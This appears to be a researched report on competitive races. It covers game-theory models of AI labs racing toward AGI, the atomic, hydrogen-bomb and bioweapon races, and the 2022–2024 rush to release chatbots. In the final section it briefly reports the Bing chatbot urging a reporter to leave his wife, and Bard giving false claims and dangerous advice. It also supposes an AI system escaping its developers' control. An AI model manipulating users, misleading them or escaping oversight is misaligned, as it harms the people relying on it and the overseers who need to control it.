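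Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, which they call "crazy". A company that sincerely thought the danger was tiny would behave the same way. Stopping when the rival won't is the worst outcome for a company, because it loses business to the rival and the disaster can still happen.

The result depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational. In the example that the paper plots, disaster strikes on average after one unit of time if the race continues. When news of a stop takes two units of time on average to reach the rival, the formulas give these outcomes:

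| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens between two rational companies |
|---|---|
| **Below 9%** | They race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium |
| **9% to 17%** | Stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria |
| **Above 17%** | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

At 30 per cent trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever is at most about 24 per cent.

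These trust levels are low because racing in this example is close to suicidal, so even a small chance that the rival will reciprocate makes stopping attractive. If the hazard is 40 per cent lower, the formulas imply that companies race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each thinks the other is at least 38 per cent likely to be rational. Rivals therefore need much more trust in each other to stop racing when they think the danger is serious than when they agree it is extreme.

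### Whether rivals should know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that telling bitter rivals about each other's capability makes their race more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a reason to share that information anyway. In one version of its model, a company keeps each new system internal for a fixed time, and its rival learns of the system only at release. A company can break a pacing agreement and race unseen until then. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, it can't catch up.

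In the middle range, pacing therefore works only if the delay before release is short. If safety rises at half of racing speed, then at the paper's discount rate pacing remains stable for delays of up to about 0.2 units of time when the hazard is 0.7, and about 0.6 units when it is 0.9. With a longer delay, both companies would still prefer that both pace, but each would gain by cheating, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The paper suggests that companies let outside evaluators, such as those from the nonprofit METR, track their internal models before release.

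The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so nobody can respond to a close follower who uses the information to cut corners. In the pacing model, companies learn what their rivals are doing in time to respond, and the prospect of that response deters cheating.

An evaluator who publishes how capable each company's internal models are could expose companies that break an agreed pace, but could also show the company in second place how close it is to the leader. Reporting only whether each company has kept to the pace would reveal less about the gap.

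Fudenberg and Koh found another way transparency can backfire. A company that hears quickly when its rival stops loses little by racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, but if both companies wait for proof, neither stops. In their example, each company thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. The two can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the companies can stop together again. This reversal occurs only when each company puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent, so it is a weak argument against transparency in general. It suggests, though, that slightly faster monitoring may not help companies that deeply distrust each other.

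### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when there are more. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as humans. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

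When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the winner's AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. One reason is that a company's safety work protects people only if that company wins. With five equal companies, each wins one time in five, while extra speed helps a company beat any of the other four.

Above a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative, but the companies race anyway. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every company, and the chance of a catastrophe is 60 per cent. The expected value of achieving AGI is then 40 − 60 = −20. But a company that stays out while four rivals race still faces the 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is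 −60. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected payoff is 8 − 60 = −52. Joining is therefore better unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 7 percentage points.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, saying that a company that would suffer from the catastrophe anyway may as well join the race and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, but there are other possible explanations, such as a belief that their own company is safer than its rivals.

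The critical number of companies also affects whether limiting computing power makes AGI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it. Restricting the supply of chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few companies.

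### The contest and the hazard externality

A company might race because it wants to beat its rivals or because most of the danger it creates falls on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three.

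Gan calculates how much safer one more month of development must make the industry before a company accepts the delay. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, companies lose only 0.25 per cent from a month's delay, because their profits arrive later. They accept the delay if it cuts the total hazard by at least that much.

A company that slows down alone also worries that the delay will reduce its chance of winning the prize, which adds 2.5 points to its expected loss, for a total of 2.75 per cent. It removes only its own third of the danger, so a third of the month's benefit has to offset the whole loss. The required cut is therefore three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. The rest of the benefit goes to its rivals, which is the hazard externality.

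The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause. The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for the length of development.

| | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No hazard externality** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
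| **No contest for the prize** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is close to a pause at first. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months there is nearly 3,000 times as much. By then, 0.06 per cent of it is more than a company's entire supply at the start. If the companies would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 47 per cent.

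The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. They differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the relative weight of every reason to hurry, including the prize.

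These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability. Gan sets competitive pressure at whatever strength makes companies choose that split. The model therefore can't test whether competitive pressure drives real companies. It shows how strong that pressure would have to be for companies to race even though they believed the danger was that high.

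Companies may not believe the risk is that high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though those surveys didn't ask specifically about development at full speed. Executives who share that view would race even if nobody could overtake them, and a truce over the prize would do little to slow them.

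Gan's common rule also leaves out harm to the public. It maximizes the companies' joint payoff, so it corrects only for the danger each company poses to the other two. Counting harm to everyone else would be a reason to make the rule stricter.

More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. When Gan makes all three companies raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they respond by putting the other 75 per cent into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects agreements that cover only safety controls, such as the White House accord of September 2026, to have little effect on speed.

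### What one company can do alone

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, because they need less speed to have the same chance of winning against a slower rival. All of the companies can end up better off.

Gan finds that when one company holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But with one competitor nearly out of the race, a head start over the remaining ones is also worth more, which encourages each rival to speed up.

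If the companies start level and one slows down slightly, the others' response depends on how many companies there are and how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins. With two companies, the rival always slows down too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps anyway, and with four, only if it is more than eight times as large. A promise to slow down that works between two companies could therefore fail or backfire with more companies.

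When one of Gan's three companies goes down to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this drop comes from the careful company's own restraint, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if its rivals hadn't reacted.

Even this modest effect depends on Gan's assumption that each company creates a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced company creates danger, so if two companies are equally advanced, restraint by one doesn't reduce the danger unless the other responds.

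### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that can each release an AI system now or later, without knowing whether it is safe. An early release wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the company can withdraw it. A company that waits can run its own tests, which are less conclusive, and can learn from its rival's release. Because the two systems are built in similar ways, an accident with one suggests that the other may also be unsafe.

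If the risk that the system is unsafe is low, both companies may release too early because each wants the larger share. If the risk is higher, each would prefer the other to go first, so only one releases early or neither does, even though they would earn more in total if both did. If the risk is higher still, neither releases early, and neither would if they were coordinating.

That caution is excessive only from the companies' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best if neither company releases early. They also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has escaped its developers' control. Such a system could destroy both the company that released it and the rival that would have learned from the mistake.

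The similarity between the two systems has a second effect, which makes a rush more likely. If one company's system turns out to be safe, the other's probably is too, so each company can expect a serious competitor later and has more reason to win customers now.

Rushing to release is sometimes the only equilibrium and sometimes one of several. Choi and colleagues call the latter case a race driven by "fear of missing out". Each company releases early because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. The number of companies, the prize and the danger are the same in both outcomes. These conditions limit which outcomes are possible, but the companies' expectations determine which one occurs.

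A promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it could change those expectations and end a race of this kind without making the prize smaller or removing a competitor. Where racing is the only equilibrium, the same promise would fail, and the companies would need a common rule, faster safety research or a smaller prize. Which situation AI companies are in depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is, and Gan cites estimates ranging from 5 to 75 per cent.

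## The nuclear and biological arms races, 1942 to 1972

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company that sees its rival stop usually has a reason to stop too. The leaders of the American atomic bomb project were in that position in late 1944, when they learned that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. They continued the project, and the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in August 1945.

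### Racing a rival that had dropped out

The United States began work on an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The next year, according to the Department of Energy's official history, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that the German government seemed to be backing uranium research, and urged him to do the same. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and called it the Manhattan Project. The project's scientists and administrators firmly believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

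The Germans concluded before 1942 was over that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. Their research went on, but never on an industrial scale, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found the answer in documents at Strasbourg in November 1944. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later remark that this was eight months before the first American test.

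One reason the work continued was the war with Japan. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites minutes from May 1943 in which the project's military committee favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. The committee thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Many of the scientists didn't know about this discussion. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, said in an interview for IEER's *always the target* that in 1944 he and his colleagues certainly expected the target to be Germany.

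Another reason was the money and prestige already at stake. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves answered, according to his own record, that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove the "race element" but not the need to go ahead.

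Competition explains why the United States started building a bomb much better than why it finished one. In 1945, a claim that the race with Germany had left no choice would have contradicted Groves's own notes.

### The man who left

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He says in *Rotblat Account* that he joined only to stop Hitler from using such a weapon unopposed. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

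Rotblat later asked why so few others left. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Secrecy also made it hard for anyone to follow Rotblat in leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he told them he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein, says Groves tried to limit news about Germany to keep the scientists working.

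Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the argument of another biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists who wanted to return to liberated Paris, and the head of the British team had an interest in removing everyone who wasn't British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Rotblat may also have wanted to leave at the time. Whichever motive mattered more, his departure had no visible effect on a project that employed more than 100,000 people.

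Those who stayed did discuss whether to continue. Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting in early 1945 to ask why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he recalls that the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, warned him against holding the meeting, then came and dominated it. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet to found the United Nations. The roughly twenty people there agreed that it would be dangerous to organize the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. They also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret unless somebody demonstrated it. Wilson himself called this a "rationalization", but it was a serious argument for continuing that did not depend on the need to beat Germany.

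### The petitions of 1945

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had more time to think because they had already solved their main technical problems. On 11 June 1945 seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb. They wanted the United States to reveal the weapon by exploding it in an uninhabited place. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an agreement to control the weapon.

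The report came too late, because a committee advising the President had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, forwarded the report with a covering note that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken its impact. Four days later, a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

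The physicist Leo Szilard then appealed directly to President Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America. He and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's page on it. Gene Dannen, who published the list of signers, found that officials later sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them lost their jobs. He infers that officials made the lists in order to retaliate.

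Historians still argue about whether the bombings were necessary. The US government's own Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without them, and probably by 1 November. If that is right, the scientists were asking the government to give up fairly little. Their failure is weak evidence about competition, because the obstacle was a government that had already decided and a chain of command that controlled what it read.

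Atomic scientists had more influence after the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how they had organized groups by the end of 1945 to campaign for international control of atomic energy, and how a version of the idea became official American policy within months.

### Four years alone

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the front-runner more careful, because the front-runner has no other use for the lead. The American government had other uses. Its postwar army was too small to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe, so the government relied on the bomb for defence. Many officials also expected the monopoly to give them power in negotiations, although Secretary of State James Byrnes soon found that it wasn't helping him with the Soviets.

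The American lead didn't discourage the Soviet Union either. Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. One explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state arms to protect itself, its rivals feel less safe and arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. American bombs offset the Soviet army in Europe, but Soviet leaders saw them as a threat. Fear may not have been Stalin's main motive, though. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he wasn't especially frightened of the bomb or of an arms race, and that he believed he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces.

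Confidence in the lead also weakened the case for giving it up. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use what it had, and in 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. According to the historian Houghton, the consensus in Washington was that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been much more accurate, warning in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came just under five years after their warning and about four years after the first American test.

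A more ruthless American government could have tried to use the monopoly to end the race, but it would have had to threaten or attack the Soviet Union with a small arsenal, which Zaidi and Dafoe put at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. The American lead in usable force was much smaller than its lead in knowledge. In this case, a lead of about four years did not end the race when the leader was unwilling to stop its rival by force and the rival was determined to catch up, but we can't infer from it what a greater military advantage would have done.

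### Who had to go first

The most serious attempt to stop the race began in March 1946 with a report for the State Department by a group that included Oppenheimer. The group thought inspectors alone could not catch a government secretly building bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium from the mine onwards and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Its plants would be spread across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in phases.

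Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch was a financier whom Congress liked and who knew little about atomic energy. He kept the international authority but left mining to private industry, and he added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan with the steps in nearly the opposite order.

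| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up in stages as controls take effect | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Control** | An international authority runs dangerous activities and inspects or licenses the rest | Two committees under the Security Council |
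| **Violations** | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with a veto |
| **Who is exposed if the deal collapses early** | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Baruch's sequence of steps required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and its progress before the Americans gave up anything important. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace complained that these secrets were the only two cards the Soviets held, and that the United States wanted to see them before deciding whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's sequence, the Americans would destroy their bombs before they could tell whether the Soviets were building any. Each government was asking the other to risk the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the zero a player gets for cooperating when the other does not.

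Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changed its position on Baruch's proposal. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan failed within weeks. Ten countries voted for it, but the Soviets could still block it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure was overdetermined and that better negotiators would probably have failed too, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either.

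Others put more weight on Baruch's choices. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann attacked his demand to abolish the veto. They argued that a government that broke the treaty would face the threat of war whether or not there was a veto. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch. There were also signs that the Soviet position was shifting. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a 1947 Soviet proposal was very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Holloway thinks Stalin may only have been trying to deny the Americans a political advantage.

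Baruch made a bad situation worse, but Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. That supports Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict, although they acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The order of steps was not entirely Baruch's idea either. According to State Department minutes, he told colleagues that two leading senators were emphatic about proceeding by stages.

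Writers on AI draw several lessons from this episode. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that giving a single body a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to control in some ways, because private companies develop it, the barriers to entry are lower, and a dangerous AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test. But they also point out that the great powers had more sharply opposed interests in 1946 than they do today, and knew less about each other.

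### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Within weeks the US Atomic Energy Commission was considering whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". In a memorandum reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners described a weapon that could obliterate 100 or more square miles and said they could not settle the question themselves.

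The US government's scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought such a programme had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but they saw no upper limit to the weapon's power and expected its use to kill vast numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it.

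The committee also answered the argument that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. The six wrote that an American programme would not deter them, and that if they ever used the bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. On this view, America could tolerate being the only side to hold back, which removes the main reason to race in a prisoner's dilemma. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, so a pledge might work even without inspectors. The committee was not pacifist, and in the same report it asked for more fissionable material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

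Truman decided the other way on 31 January 1950. People who were there said the final meeting took about seven minutes. He asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, was told they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice.

The people around Truman disagreed about whether competition with the Soviets left the United States no choice but to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners opposed going ahead. A fourth, Lewis Strauss, campaigned hard for the bomb, as did the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee. The military chiefs said it would be intolerable for the Soviets to have the weapon if the Americans did not. In November 1949 a senator on McMahon's committee mentioned the secret project on television, which made it much harder for Truman to refuse quietly. The Communists had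 just won the civil war in China, and Truman's opponents were already accusing him of weakness.

The expected Soviet bomb was probably the strongest single reason, since the other reasons would have had little force without it. But nobody in Washington knew how far Soviet work had gone. Acting on the committee's more relaxed view of the danger would have hurt Truman politically at home. A president who trusted Oppenheimer more and had less to fear from Congress could have tried Fermi and Rabi's pledge first, with the support of most of his official atomic advisers.

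American restraint might only have delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if such a weapon was possible, they could only delay it by some years. The Americans tested one in November 1952 and the Soviets tested a comparable design in November 1955. If the Soviets had kept to the same schedule without an American test to spur them on, the delay would have been three years. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

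Even so, waiting might have been safe. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, compared the two programmes' timetables in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the one it dropped on Hiroshima, so it would not have been defenceless without a hydrogen bomb. York's conclusion is compatible with Sakharov's, because even if the Soviets were bound to build the weapon, the Americans may still have been free to let them build it first.

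### Two agreements in 1972

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that limited some of their countries' weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two missile-defence sites. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

The security dilemma explains why it made sense to limit defences. If one country builds a shield, the other can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so it builds more missiles to get through. Limiting shields removed a reason for both sides to add missiles.

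The agreements also avoided the problem that had defeated Baruch. Each side could count the other's missile silos from satellite photographs it was already taking, without sending inspectors, so neither had to reveal anything new or go first. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide their weapons from them.

The limits largely held. Both sides kept observing the freeze after it expired in 1977, and the treaty on defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviets broke that treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. But the freeze covered only launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which could not be counted from space. Both countries put several warheads on each missile,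 and their arsenals kept growing.

Verification had improved since 1946. Each side also now had enough weapons to strike back after an attack, so extra missiles added little to its security and were easier to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can strike back, and they see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. ControlAI is more hopeful, and cites the missile talks as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on questions of survival.

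The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, went much further on paper, committing its members to give up an entire class of weapons. But it set up no inspections. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb, and satellite images can't show the difference. The Soviet Union had also refused to admit foreign inspectors.

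The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the true cause became public only after scientists from the programme defected and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

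The contrast suggests that verification matters a great deal, but the two agreements differed in other ways. The missile limits let both sides keep nearly everything they had, while the convention required them to give up everything, so they had more to gain by cheating on the convention.

The Soviets sped up their biological weapons programme after the United States had stopped its own, so this case is also hard to explain as an ordinary race. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Historians disagree about how far the Soviet leadership shared that belief or merely found it useful. If the belief was sincere, fear of an imaginary American programme drove the Soviet one, much as fear of an imagined German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project after 1942.

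The Americans did not resume making biological weapons, even after Sverdlovsk made them suspicious of the Soviets. Nixon's advisers had concluded that such weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and that developing them might show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The United States could therefore do without them whether or not the Soviets did. Oppenheimer's committee had argued the same about the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier.

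## The race to release chatbots since 2022

OpenAI built ChatGPT in thirteen days, partly because its executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. The launch on 30 November 2022 set off a scramble among the big technology companies, which people who think competition makes AI developers careless often cite as evidence.

### A chatbot in thirteen days

Current and former OpenAI employees told Kevin Roose of the New York Times how ChatGPT came to be released. The blog post *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints his column. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI had nearly finished its next model, GPT-4, after months of testing, and planned to release it early in 2023. Executives then told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. They were worried about rivals, and they also wanted users' reactions to help them improve GPT-4. Staff went back to an unreleased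 chatbot that used an upgraded version of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Some OpenAI employees were nervous about rushing out ChatGPT unfinished, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Others thought it would bore people. *Cage match in valley 2 Google suits up* (2023) quotes a press account in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Helen Toner, who was on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI at the time of the launch, said in 2024 that the board learned of it from Twitter.

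Reporters for the Atlantic later identified the rival that people at OpenAI had in mind as Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. By its own account, Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI was therefore hurrying to beat a company that was holding back, much as the Manhattan Project raced a German programme that had stalled. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

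Competition clearly brought ChatGPT's launch forward, but it may not have made OpenAI less careful with its strongest model, because the company kept testing GPT-4 until March 2023. OpenAI's executives thought ChatGPT was weak and rather dull, and they badly underestimated how competitors would react to its release.

### Bing and Bard

Google had demonstrated a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the public. In December 2022 its research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. But Roose reports that Google also declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and fast-tracked many of its AI products.

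Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and when reporters noticed two days later, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Employees who tried Bard before its public release on 21 March found worse faults. Bloomberg reported that one called it a "pathological liar" and that another got scuba-diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. Members of the safety team wrote a risk assessment saying that Bard wasn't ready. According to Bloomberg, their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled the assessment. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental release with extra safeguards.

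The New York Times reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft also gave written warnings in 2022 that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of its Bing chatbot in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had done this without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He said the board heard reports of Bing acting strangely but did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft denied testing GPT-4 in India without approval, then confirmed it.

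Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot on 7 February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI was still testing, so some of the public used the model five weeks before OpenAI released it. Within ten days the chatbot had told Roose to leave his wife and be with it instead, and Microsoft had limited each conversation to five questions. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defending public testing that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." His argument is fair for faults that show up only in long conversations with strangers, but it is a poor excuse for faults that users in India had already run into.

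Google's case is stronger evidence than Microsoft's that competition makes companies less careful. Google had held back a chatbot for well over a year because it worried about wrong answers, but it released one within four months of ChatGPT, although its own reviewers still had the same worry. Microsoft is harder to describe as a victim of the race, because it chose to start the contest when it had about 3 per cent of the search market and little to lose. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Microsoft gained little from the contest, as Bing's share of searches hardly rose over the following year.

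### Less time for tests

These early chatbots mostly embarrassed their makers. Later models could do more harm, and in 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new ones rigorously. GPT-4o, in May 2024, was its first major opportunity to apply a new procedure for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and some complained. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One person said, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

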